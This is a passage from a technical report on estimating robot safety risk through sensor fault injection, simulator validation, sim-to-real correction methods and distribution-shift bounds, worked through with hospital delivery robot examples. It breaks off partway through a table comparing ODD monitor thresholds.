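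A black image can also cause harm, as can a frozen one, for example if the arm drops a glass bottle over a patient. After the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with a black wrist image and 2.0% with a frozen one. The difference, six drops against three, could easily be chance. But in versions of the models without joint readings, a black wrist image led to drops in 28.7% of episodes for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T, a similar model from NVIDIA.

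Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real arm. The arm completed the task nine times when the fixed camera's image was black, five times when that image was frozen, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched an object it should have avoided. In simulation, the arm tended to move closer to its joint limits when an image froze, but the real arm did not do this consistently.

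Repairs for sensing faults also need a separate check for harm. When the fixed camera's image was black, replacing π0.5's internal representation of it with the average for normal training images raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%. It also raised the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%.

One defence is for the robot to stop when its sensor data are too old. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, built such a rule into a simulated race car with a lidar, a laser distance sensor. This kind of rule fails if a faulty camera driver puts a new timestamp on each copy of an old image. The robot would then have to compare successive images, since two separately captured images are almost never identical in every pixel.

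### Harm given a fault, and how often the fault occurs

Real faults are too rare to wait for, so testers create them on purpose (fault injection). This lets them measure the chance of harm once a fault is present. To make a claim about all deliveries, they also need to know how often the fault occurs.

Let f be the share of deliveries with the fault, h₁ the contact probability in those deliveries, and h₀ the contact probability in all others. The overall contact probability is

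θ = (1 − f)h₀ + f h₁.

If the front camera freezes in 1 of 10,000 deliveries and the robot hits someone in 20% of those, the fault contributes 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 contacts per delivery. That is 2% of the hospital's limit of one in 1,000. Quoting the 20% as the robot's failure probability would overstate the fault's contribution by a factor of 10,000.

Estimating h₁ and f takes different evidence. With 20 contacts in 100 suitable injected runs, the 95% upper bound on h₁ is about 28%. Without injection, testers would wait 50,000 deliveries on average for one contact caused by this fault. But injected runs can't be used to estimate f, because the testers chose how many faults to inject. To show with 95% confidence that the camera freezes in at most 1 of 10,000 deliveries, the maker needs records of 29,956 independent deliveries without a freeze. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound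 of 0.000028 on f × h₁. It holds with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

How long a fault lasts can change f far more than a better test of h₁ would. Suppose the camera freezes once in 1,000 operating hours and the robot makes six-minute deliveries without a break. If the camera recovers after each delivery, the fault affects 1 delivery in 10,000. If it stays frozen until the end of an eight-hour shift, one freeze affects about 40 deliveries on average. With the same 20% chance of contact in each affected delivery, the fault then adds 0.0008 to the probability of contact per delivery, which is four fifths of the hospital's limit.

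### EAST: injecting faults into a digital twin

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, used a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of a physical system, to test a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as handing over a block and opening a microwave. Two neural-network policies, ACT and RDT, controlled the robot. Only one of the eight fault types is a sensing fault, which hides the target object in the camera images. The others change the instruction, an object's position or friction, a gripper command, or the timing of the arms.

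Tian and colleagues injected each fault type into 200 runs, and the robot broke a safety rule in 699 of the 1,600 runs (43.7%). In the 200 runs with the target hidden, the robot encountered the danger that the fault was meant to create in 150 and broke a safety rule in 85. The chance of a violation is therefore 42.5% per injected fault but 56.7% per encounter. To estimate how often violations occur, a safety claim has to multiply the first rate by the frequency of the fault, or the second by the frequency of the encounter.

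The overall rate of rule violations depends on the mix of faults. All 200 runs with a handover timing fault broke a rule, and excluding them lowers the overall rate to 35.6%. No real robot meets the eight kinds of fault equally often, so neither overall rate estimates how often a robot would break a rule in operation.

It is also unclear how many of the violations the faults caused. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues recorded no safety failures in 600 runs without a fault. But EAST counts a safety failure only if the robot encountered the danger being tested, and none of the fault-free runs counted as containing one, so this result does not show that the policies never break a rule without a fault. For each of five quite different faults, including changed friction and a delayed arm, the runs had 67 or 68 violations, possibly because the policies break a rule in about a third of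 runs anyway. Applying the same rules to the fault-free runs, whether or not they contain a test danger, would give h₀ and show whether this explanation is right.

In the separate experiment, the robot completed the task but broke a rule in 82 of EAST's 515 valid tests. In one of these, it put a container down in the wrong place and later corrected the mistake.

### The ESREL tool for hands near a robot arm

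*A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications* (Ma, Patel and colleagues, ESREL, 2025) presents a workcell simulator. A seven-joint Panda arm welds or drills a workpiece, with two human hands at random positions around it. In each trial, the simulator injects one fault into the position sensor of a randomly chosen joint and randomizes the fault's type, size, starting time and duration. A recorded sample counts as a safety violation if the arm's tool is less than 0.2 m from the centre of a hand.

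Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials per task, half with a bias and half with noise. The bias trials produced 1,402 violating samples in welding and 1,092 in drilling, and the noise trials produced none. A bias often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly. With noise, the arm's path planner usually found no path until the noise stopped, so the robot fell behind or skipped a step.

These counts cannot serve as h₁ because an average welding trial with a bias contained about 2,100 samples, so all 1,402 violations could have come from one trial or from many. The 100 trials with noise had no violations, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation per trial at 3.0% for this planner and this range of noise. A robot whose planner keeps going with noisy readings could do much worse. The monitor also measures only the distance to the end of the arm, so it would miss the robot's elbow hitting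 a hand.

### Sensors that fail together

Makers often fit a second sensor in case one fails. Suppose the hospital robot's camera and laser scanner each fail in 1 of 10,000 deliveries. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same delivery is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's faults have a cause that disables both sensors, such as a loose power cable. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. Joint failures then occur in about 0.05 × 0.0001 of deliveries, or once in 200,000, which is about 500 times as often as if the faults were independent. Shared causes account for almost all of these failures, so making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold if the beta factor stayed the same, rather than the hundredfold expected with independent faults.

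The beta factor is hard to measure. If the maker has records of 20 independent camera faults and the scanner kept working in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the shared fraction is still 13.9%. It is more practical to look for common causes in the design, such as a shared power supply, clock or computer, or a cleaner using the same greasy cloth on both sensors. Injecting one fault at a time, as Ma and colleagues did, cannot reveal the effect of a shared cause.

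Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, tested simultaneous sensor failures on a simulated robot that drives to a goal among 20 obstacles. The robot has two cameras and a lidar, and its neural network copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal in 500 episodes per condition.

| | Lidar working | Lidar off |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 96.6% | 83.8% |
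| Both cameras off | 64.6% | 45.2% |

Performance drops by 12.8 percentage points without the lidar, 32.0 without the cameras, and 51.4 without either, which is more than the sum of the two separate drops. The average number of collisions per episode rises from 2.3 with all sensors to 80.5 with none.

A second sensor can also make a robot more vulnerable. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained another version without a lidar, and it reached the goal in 95.2% of episodes with working cameras. The version trained with a lidar reached it in only 83.8% when the lidar was off. With the cameras off, the lidar version did better, succeeding in 64.6% of episodes against 53.4%. Training with a lidar therefore raises the success rate when the cameras fail by about as much as it lowers it when the lidar fails, so by this measure the lidar's value depends on which sensor fails more often. However, the lidar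 version also collided more with the cameras off, 40.1 times per episode against 13.9, although a robot can also avoid collisions by getting stuck. Each version comes from a single training run, and the simulated lidar had no noise.

### Severity levels and measured faults

Recent tests of corrupted camera and lidar data often use severity levels that make results comparable but don't match any particular robot's faults. *RobustVLA* (2025), for example, sets noise as a percentage of the largest permitted value for each type of input or output. Windmann and colleagues based some of their ranges on published fault sizes, but describe the final limits as standardized settings rather than estimates of what happens in the field. They tested forecasting models rather than robots, and they recommend checking a system against its own recorded faults before use.

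*A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (Felix, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using physical units. The researchers removed about 15–40% of the points from real lidar recordings and added 1–5 cm of noise, among other changes, at four levels from light to extreme. They based these ranges on observation and sensor physics, not on how often faults occur in service. They measured how well programs could locate the sensor, not how a robot behaved.

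The same level affects different sensors very differently. In one indoor recording, raising the level from light to extreme increased one localization program's average position error from 0.19 m to 4.06 m with one lidar, but left it at about 0.09 m with another. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a 4 m error could put the robot on the wrong side of a wall.

The effect of a sensing fault also depends on the task. In *StableVLA* (2026), a robot arm completed 93.2% of long tasks with clean images, but only 59.2%, 28.8% and 3.4% at noise levels 3, 4 and 5. On a set of object-handling tasks, it completed 83.0% at level 5. *LIBERO-Plus* shows a similar gap for OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 96.3% of one set of tasks under image noise but 63.5% of the long ones. Noise probably affects long tasks more because one early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

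Some experiments measure the sensor degradation a robot encounters. In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026), a drone flew through a 28 m corridor with obstacles, and on average 25–30% of the pixels in its depth images were degraded. A hospital could measure the same percentage in its own corridors, then test at the levels it finds and weight each level by how often it occurs.

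Those weights can reverse priorities. Suppose a robot fails long tasks at the rates reported in *StableVLA*, and encounters noise level 3 in 1% of its tasks and level 5 in 0.01%. A task is much more likely to fail at level 5, but level 3 accounts for about 40 times as many failed tasks.

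## From simulated scenarios to real operation

Many of the test campaigns described so far ran in simulation, where a delivery costs almost nothing and nobody can get hurt. But a simulated failure rate applies to a simulated hospital, and a buyer wants to know how often the robot would fail in her own.

### Two approximations

A simulated scenario model makes two separate approximations: how often each condition occurs, and what happens when it does. Let pᵢ and θᵢ be the real weight and contact probability of condition i, and qᵢ and sᵢ the simulated ones. The error in the simulated failure probability is then

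Σ qᵢsᵢ − Σ pᵢθᵢ = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)sᵢ + Σ pᵢ(sᵢ − θᵢ).

On the right-hand side, the first sum is the error from the wrong mix of conditions and the second is the error from the wrong outcomes. Neither depends on the number of runs. A hundred million simulated deliveries would give a very precise value for Σ qᵢsᵢ, but that value could still be far from the real rate.

The two errors can also cancel out, which makes both hard to notice. Suppose a simulator of site A sends 2% of deliveries past the blind doorway instead of 1%, and fewer along empty corridors. Its simulated people also dodge too well, so the contact probability at the doorway is 0.01 instead of 0.02. The simulated rate is then 0.000469, almost the same as the real rate of 0.00047. But if the maker enters the correct weights for site B, the simulator gives a rate of 0.00185, while the real rate there is 0.00285.

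The maker can check the mix of simulated scenarios against a log of deliveries, but checking the simulated outcomes requires real runs under the same conditions. How accurate the simulated outcomes must be depends on what the test is for. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated vehicles, said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. A simulator with accurate brakes and unrealistically flawless camera images could predict the hospital robot's stopping distance well, but not how often it overlooks a nurse.

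### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method called SureSim that uses a few real trials to correct many simulated ones:

1. State a distribution of real environments, such as objects and their starting positions, and draw n + N environments from it independently.
2. Build a matching simulation of each environment and run the policy in all of them.
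3. Pick n of the environments at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
4. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores in these n pairs.
5. Add this correction to the average of all simulated scores, and calculate a confidence interval.

If Yᵢ is the real score in environment i and fᵢ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fⱼ,

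where the first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers all n + N simulations. This is an application of prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions.

Suppose the pharmacy arm tries to pick up ten medicine boxes, once in reality and once in simulation:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 7 | 2 |
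| **Simulated failure** | 0 | 1 |

The real arm succeeds with seven of ten boxes and the simulated arm with nine, so the correction is (7 − 9)/10 = −0.20. In another 1,000 simulations, the arm succeeds 880 times. The success rate across all 1,010 simulations is 0.88, and adding the correction gives a corrected rate of 0.68.

The simulator makes the estimate more precise only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. Here, the differences have a variance of 0.16 and the real scores 0.21, so the simulator helps somewhat. Suppose instead that the one simulated failure had involved a box that the real arm picked up. The totals would still be seven and nine and the estimate 0.68, but the variance of the differences would be 0.36. The tester would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

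### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took more than 2,000 other models from an existing library. The arm received partial credit, for example 0.5 for grasping the object without completing the task.

One of the two policies evaluated, a diffusion policy, had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other, π0, is a general-purpose model that had additional training on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 pairs, and the table gives averages over 100 random selections of pairs.

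| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Simulated score, paired objects | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Simulated score, additional objects | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
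| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Further simulations would have helped little, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely the testers know the correction.

In the last column, the real robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. Safety claims usually concern failures that are also rare. If the hospital robot touches someone in one delivery in 1,000, 60 paired deliveries will probably include no contact. At 95% confidence, the real robot could still touch someone in up to 4.9% of deliveries in which the simulated robot does not. To show with the same confidence that the simulator misses a contact in at most one delivery in 1,000, the testers need 2,995 pairs without a miss, which is as many real deliveries as they would need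 without a simulator.

### Where the environments come from

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the environments are independent draws from the stated distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately. Badithela and colleagues assembled the real objects themselves and took the additional models from elsewhere, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

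This could have affected the result. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on library objects in the same simulator. The correction is calculated only from the pairs, so it cannot remove this gap. Putting the published averages into the formula gives about 0.78, but the average real score was 0.825. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but library objects may also be harder to pick up.

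SureSim therefore corrects the outcomes but not the mix of conditions. If the hospital's testers run all their paired deliveries at night, they could get a narrow confidence interval that excludes the real rate at midday. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) also combines a few real tests with many simulated ones and defines real performance as an average over a distribution of real conditions.

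### Correct rankings with wrong failure rates

Many validation studies test whether a simulator ranks policies in the right order. They often report Pearson's correlation, which is 1 whenever the simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. Suppose three releases of the hospital robot have real contact probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and the simulator estimates each at half its real value. The ranking and the correlation are perfect, but the second release appears to meet the limit of one in 1,000 although its real rate is twice the limit.

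Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) found errors this large in *YUBI-Real2Sim*. They built simulations of three real workspaces from video footage and compared two policies on three tasks in each. For each comparison, they ran each policy 20 times in reality and 80 times in simulation. The policy that did better in reality also did better in simulation in eight of the nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31.4 percentage points. In the ninth comparison, the policies succeeded eight and seven times out of 20 in reality, so their true order was uncertain.

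The simulator also attached an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it, which suppressed failures caused by slipping. This may be acceptable for choosing between policies, but it would make the simulator unsuitable for a claim about dropped glass bottles.

In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. The simulator could still underestimate safety risk, because an arm that stops early has fewer chances to hit someone.

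#### Learned video simulators

Some recent simulators are neural networks that generate the camera images likely to follow from a robot's commands, without explicit physics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared one such simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also had trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Each episode lasted only eight seconds.

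*RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its learned simulator closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies, and that the correlation rose with more trials. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Learned simulators can err in either direction, so a maker has to measure the bias of the one it uses.

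To interpret a high correlation, readers also need to know what the simulator received as input and what the researchers compared its output with. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, but the simulator received each policy's action sequence as an input. If those actions came from the real run, they already included the robot's responses to what happened in it.

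*PrimeSim* (2026) reports a perfect ranking of eight policies and an average error of 2.8 points, and *BWM* (2026) gives correlations between 0.48 and 0.99 for six learned simulators. Both use a conventional simulator as the reference, so their figures do not include that simulator's errors.

#### A comparison of three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three conventional simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies and found much weaker agreement. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the visual conditions changed. A validation result for one kind of perturbation may therefore not hold for another.

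With only five policies, these numbers are imprecise. Two unrelated rankings of five policies have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Each policy also had only five real runs for each combination of task and perturbation type.

A validation study for a safety claim should report the error in the failure rate as well as the ranking. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which simulates a surgical robot, reports the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. This measure can show that a simulator consistently overestimates success, but errors in opposite directions cancel.

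### Rare failures that averages hide

If the hospital robot touches someone in one delivery in 1,000, a simulator that never produces a contact gives the right outcome in 99.9% of deliveries but misses every harmful event. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) proposes reporting how the error is distributed across scenarios, because an average can hide rare but consequential failures. For the hospital robot, this distribution could show that the simulator is accurate in most corridors but badly wrong at a few doorways, if the testers have real data from those doorways.

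Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define a more direct measure, the False Clearance Risk:

FCR = Pr(real failure | simulated pass).

For the simulator that never produces a contact, this risk equals the robot's real failure probability, so a simulated pass provides no information about safety.

Zhan and colleagues studied smart-home devices rather than robots. Their simulator passed all 240 light-switching tests, but a camera recorded 42 brief failures, such as a lamp that was still on when the system checked it. The lamps reached the right state moments later, so a check at the end would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a simulator that checks the hospital robot's position only at the end of a delivery would miss a brief contact on the way.

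*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure in one simulator as valid only if it also occurs in the others. This can help engineers filter out what *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls "false alarms", failures that come from the simulator and do not occur in reality. But engineers should investigate a failure that occurs in only one simulator before discarding it from a safety claim, because that simulator may be the only one that models wet floors properly.

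Agreement between simulators is weak evidence too. In the smart-home study, a second simulator agreed with the first on every case they shared, and only physical measurements revealed the failures both had missed.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose judging a simulator by whether it gives the right failure rate. Let θ̂ʳ and θ̂ˢ be failure probabilities estimated in the same way from real and simulated scenarios. The simulator has (ε, α) Risk Estimation Fidelity, or REF, if

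Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, for example, the two estimates must be within two percentage points of each other with at least 95% confidence.

The gap between the real and simulated results comes from chance variation in both and from the simulator's bias. If a simulator fails the check, the testers first run more simulations. If that doesn't help enough, they improve the simulator and try again. If it still fails, they report the smallest ε they can support.

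Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers of near misses in road traffic:

| | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the gap is at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 500 | 17 | 3.40% | |
| Original simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | just over 95% |

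The improved simulator passes, so they run it 50,000 times and find 1,415 near misses. The 95% interval for the simulated rate is 2.7% to 3.0%. Adding two points on each side to allow for the simulator's error gives an interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, with 90% confidence.

The simulator adds nothing useful in this example, because the 500 real scenarios alone give a narrower 90% interval of 2.1% to 4.7% by the same normal approximation. The last step also uses ε as a limit on the gap between the true failure rates, but the definition concerns the gap between the estimates, which could be close by luck. Zhao and colleagues say that combining real and simulated data properly at this stage requires a Bayesian model, which they leave to future work.

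The method is harder to use for rare failures. A tolerance of two percentage points is 20 times the hospital's limit. Suppose the robot's real contact probability is 0.0005 and the maker wants ε = 0.0005, so that their sum equals the limit. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated runs, the check would take about 7,700 real deliveries. The normal approximation also becomes unreliable with so few failures.

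REF also treats optimistic and pessimistic simulators alike, although missing a hazard is worse than a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the definition to reflect this. They also point out that two estimates can agree even if they come from different failures. A simulator might produce contacts only at doorways while the real robot hits people only when turning, and the overall rates could still match.

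### Stand-ins for dangerous trials

Testers cannot ethically stage real harmful contacts to check the simulated ones, so they have to measure something safer and draw conclusions about harmful contacts from the results.

**Near misses** are more frequent than contacts and happen in ordinary operation. Suppose the hospital robot comes within 20 cm of a person in 1% of deliveries, and one in 20 of these near misses ends in contact. The contact probability per delivery is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A few hundred deliveries give a rough estimate of the 1%, but estimating the one in 20 requires a much longer service record. The fraction of near misses that end in contact can also change with the software. If a new release steers more precisely and passes people at 15 cm, near misses will rise even if contacts fall.

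**Force measurements** show how hard the robot hits rather than how often. A tester can drive it into a force sensor mounted on a spring that is about as stiff as the relevant part of the body. If the robot doesn't brake during the impact and its motor adds no push, the peak force is

F = v√(km),

where v is the speed, k the spring's stiffness and m the moving mass. For a 40 kg robot at 0.2 m/s and an invented stiffness of 25,000 N/m, this gives 200 N. A rigidly coupled trolley with a 40 kg load raises it to 283 N, so a test without the trolley would understate the force. A sensor fixed to a wall also represents someone who cannot move away, which is a reasonable worst case for a person pinned in a corridor.

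**Props and virtual obstacles** can reproduce the situation without endangering anyone. In the learned video simulator, the Gemini Robotics Team told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. The team then recreated the scene with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This confirmed that the problem found in simulation was real, but a few selected scenes cannot show how many such problems the simulator misses.

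For vehicles, testers can use mixed reality, in which a real car responds to virtual objects. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used hundreds of matched tests to compare mixed reality with pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop testing and real driving, and found that mixed reality reproduced real failures best. The hospital robot could similarly drive along an empty corridor while software inserts a virtual nurse into its sensor data. This would test its brakes on a real floor, but not whether its sensors can detect a real nurse.

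Testers can use a dummy to check the robot's sensors and brakes together. A dummy on a motorised rail could emerge from the blind doorway 2,995 times in about 100 hours, at two minutes a pass, with a newly drawn speed, load and floor condition each time. If the testers also simulate every pass, they can estimate how often the simulator fails to predict a contact with the dummy. The robot may not detect a foam figure as easily as it detects a nurse in scrubs, but testers can check this safely by parking the robot and asking volunteers to walk past it.

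## When operation departs from the stated conditions

Conditions in a hospital can differ from those used to support a safety claim in two ways. The robot may encounter a condition outside the stated set, such as a wheeled bed in a corridor where the operational design domain (ODD) allows none. Or it may encounter only permitted conditions, but in different proportions from those used to support the claim. Both are distribution shifts, because the conditions in use no longer follow the distribution on which the evidence is based.

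A monitor on the robot can detect the bed during the delivery but not a change in proportions, because every trip past the blind doorway is permitted. That change shows up only in accumulated records. At site A, 1% of deliveries pass the doorway, and the claim of one contact in 1,000 fails once that share reaches about 3.7%. Suppose the hospital counts doorway passes in blocks of 300 deliveries and investigates any block with eight or more. If the share is still 1%, about 1% of blocks cause a false alarm. If it has risen to 3.7%, about 87% of blocks trigger an investigation. At 20 deliveries a day, a block takes 15 days, so the robot could exceed the claimed contact rate for two weeks before anyone notices.

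### Two bounds after a change in frequencies

If the hospital knows the new weights and the contact probability in each condition, it can recalculate the failure probability. Often it has only the overall rate from the old site, in which case two bounds limit how much worse the new rate can be.

Let pᵢ be the old weight of condition i, qᵢ the new weight and θᵢ the contact probability in that condition. The failure probability changes by

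θ_new − θ_old = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)θᵢ.

Conditions that have become rarer can only lower this sum. Each of the others adds at most qᵢ − pᵢ, since no probability exceeds 1. Therefore

θ_new ≤ θ_old + d, where d = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

The quantity d is the total variation distance, the share of deliveries that would have to change condition to turn one distribution into the other. From site A to site B, the share of deliveries in busy corridors rises by 0.31 and the share at the doorway rises by 0.09, so d = 0.40. The bound is also about 0.40, which is useless for a robot whose true rate at site B is 0.00285.

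The second bound multiplies instead of adding. Rewriting each new weight as the old weight times a ratio gives

θ_new = Σ (qᵢ/pᵢ)pᵢθᵢ ≤ R × θ_old,

where R is the largest ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. The ratios are 0.56 for empty corridors, 4.4 for busy ones and 10 for the doorway. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.00047 = 0.0047, less than twice the true rate.

The additive bound is better when a few deliveries involve something new. If site A opens a ramp that the robot uses once in 5,000 deliveries, the old weight of "ramp" is zero, so the ratio is infinite. But d is only 0.0002, so the failure probability is at most 0.00067 even if the robot hits someone every time it uses the ramp.

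Both bounds assume that each θᵢ is the same at both sites, which cannot be checked from a list of weights. If people at site B's doorway are in more of a hurry and the robot hits 5% of them instead of 2%, the true rate is 0.00585, which exceeds the bound of 0.0047. Finer conditions would help account for such differences. In the earlier example, half of the people at site A's doorway hurry, compared with 80% at an emergency department. Counting hurried people separately raises the largest ratio from 10 to 16 and the bound to 0.0075. A low ratio can therefore mean that the conditions are too coarse to reveal a difference between sites.

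The old failure probability is also uncertain. If 2,995 contact-free deliveries at site A support a limit of 0.001, they support a limit of only 0.01 at site B, the same as 300 contact-free deliveries there would. Bishop and Povyakalo derived this scaling for nuclear protection systems. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes of demand and give a 95% bound of about 0.001. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of the demands and gets six tests. If its share rises by ten percentage points, to 51 times its original value, the bound rises to 0.051, or 0.040 by an exact calculation. Running 300 extra tests of that class beforehand would have kept the bound at about 0.0022.

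### Shift bounds in robot learning

Robotics researchers mostly use additive bounds. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the usual upper confidence bound from simulated runs. They tested this by simulating a four-legged robot and changing how much its starting position varied, with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. Whenever the actual increase in failure probability stayed within α, the bound held at least as often as its stated confidence level.

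Their formulas also show how quickly confidence falls without this allowance. Suppose the hospital robot's real contact rate is just above 0.001 but its simulated rate is 0.0005. The robot would pass a test of 2,995 simulated deliveries about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α is hard to choose. As with Risk Estimation Fidelity, justifying a small α takes nearly as much real evidence as measuring the real rate. The smallest nonzero α in their experiment is 50 times the hospital's limit.

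*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) instead gives a guarantee for a policy trained on a random sample of N environments. The policy draws its parameters at random from a distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost in new environments from the same distribution is at most

training cost + √((D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

if costs lie between 0 and 1. Here P₀ is a distribution chosen before training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved P away from it.

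Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001 takes about 8,200 training environments, even with the paper's tighter formula, no training failures and P equal to P₀. Testing a finished policy on fresh environments takes 2,995, provided it fails in none of them.

The paper extends the guarantee to any new distribution within a stated KL divergence of the old one. The divergence from site A to site B is 0.53. The table shows each bound for that move, assuming the rate at site A is known.

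| Method | Limit on the contact probability at site B |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, simple formula | 0.53 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 |
| KL divergence, tighter calculation | 0.12 |
| Total variation distance, if no condition has a contact probability above 0.02 | 0.0085 |
| Largest ratio | 0.0047 |
| True value | 0.00285 |

The weakest bounds in the table use only the overall size of the shift, so they must allow for all the added weight falling on deliveries that end in contact. Knowing that the worst condition has a contact probability of 0.02 tightens the total variation bound by a factor of almost 50.

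Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the penalty in earlier work is the same for every controller. Their own penalty is ρ × L. Here ρ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the conditions must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L is the controller's sensitivity, the most its cost can change per unit of movement.

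The Wasserstein distance suits small changes that affect every delivery. Suppose new floor polish lowers friction from 0.60 to 0.58 everywhere. The total variation distance is 1, because no delivery now takes place at the old value, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02. If the contact probability changes by at most 0.0004 for every 0.1 of friction, the penalty is 0.00008. The maker still has to justify that limit, which the robot with the vibrating traction control would exceed. Herceg and Antunes calculate explicit limits on sensitivity for linear systems, but a robot with a neural network and wheels that can slip is nonlinear.

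Other researchers design the robot to handle distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) trains a policy for the worst distribution in a set, and *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) allows for errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. These methods may make a robot more tolerant of shift, but the maker still has to show that the hospital's distribution lies within the assumed set.

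### Monitoring the ODD in use

An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with the limits in the specification. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents one for a self-parking car. Its design starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it to measurable causes: light in lux, rainfall in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres, and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how these causes affect one another, turns the current readings into a confidence score for the object detector.

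They also refine the limits automatically, using decision trees trained on simulated runs. Two of the published rules contradict each other. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84. Engineers should check learned limits like these before using them in a robot.

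Monitors sometimes miss departures from the ODD and sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of the hospital robot's deliveries leave the ODD, and the robot hits someone in 10% of those if it carries on. Each alarm makes the robot stop, and one stop in 500 leads to a contact, perhaps because someone walking behind the robot doesn't expect it to stop. The table compares two alarm thresholds over 100,000 deliveries.

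| | Less sensitive monitor | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Departures detected | 90% | 99% |
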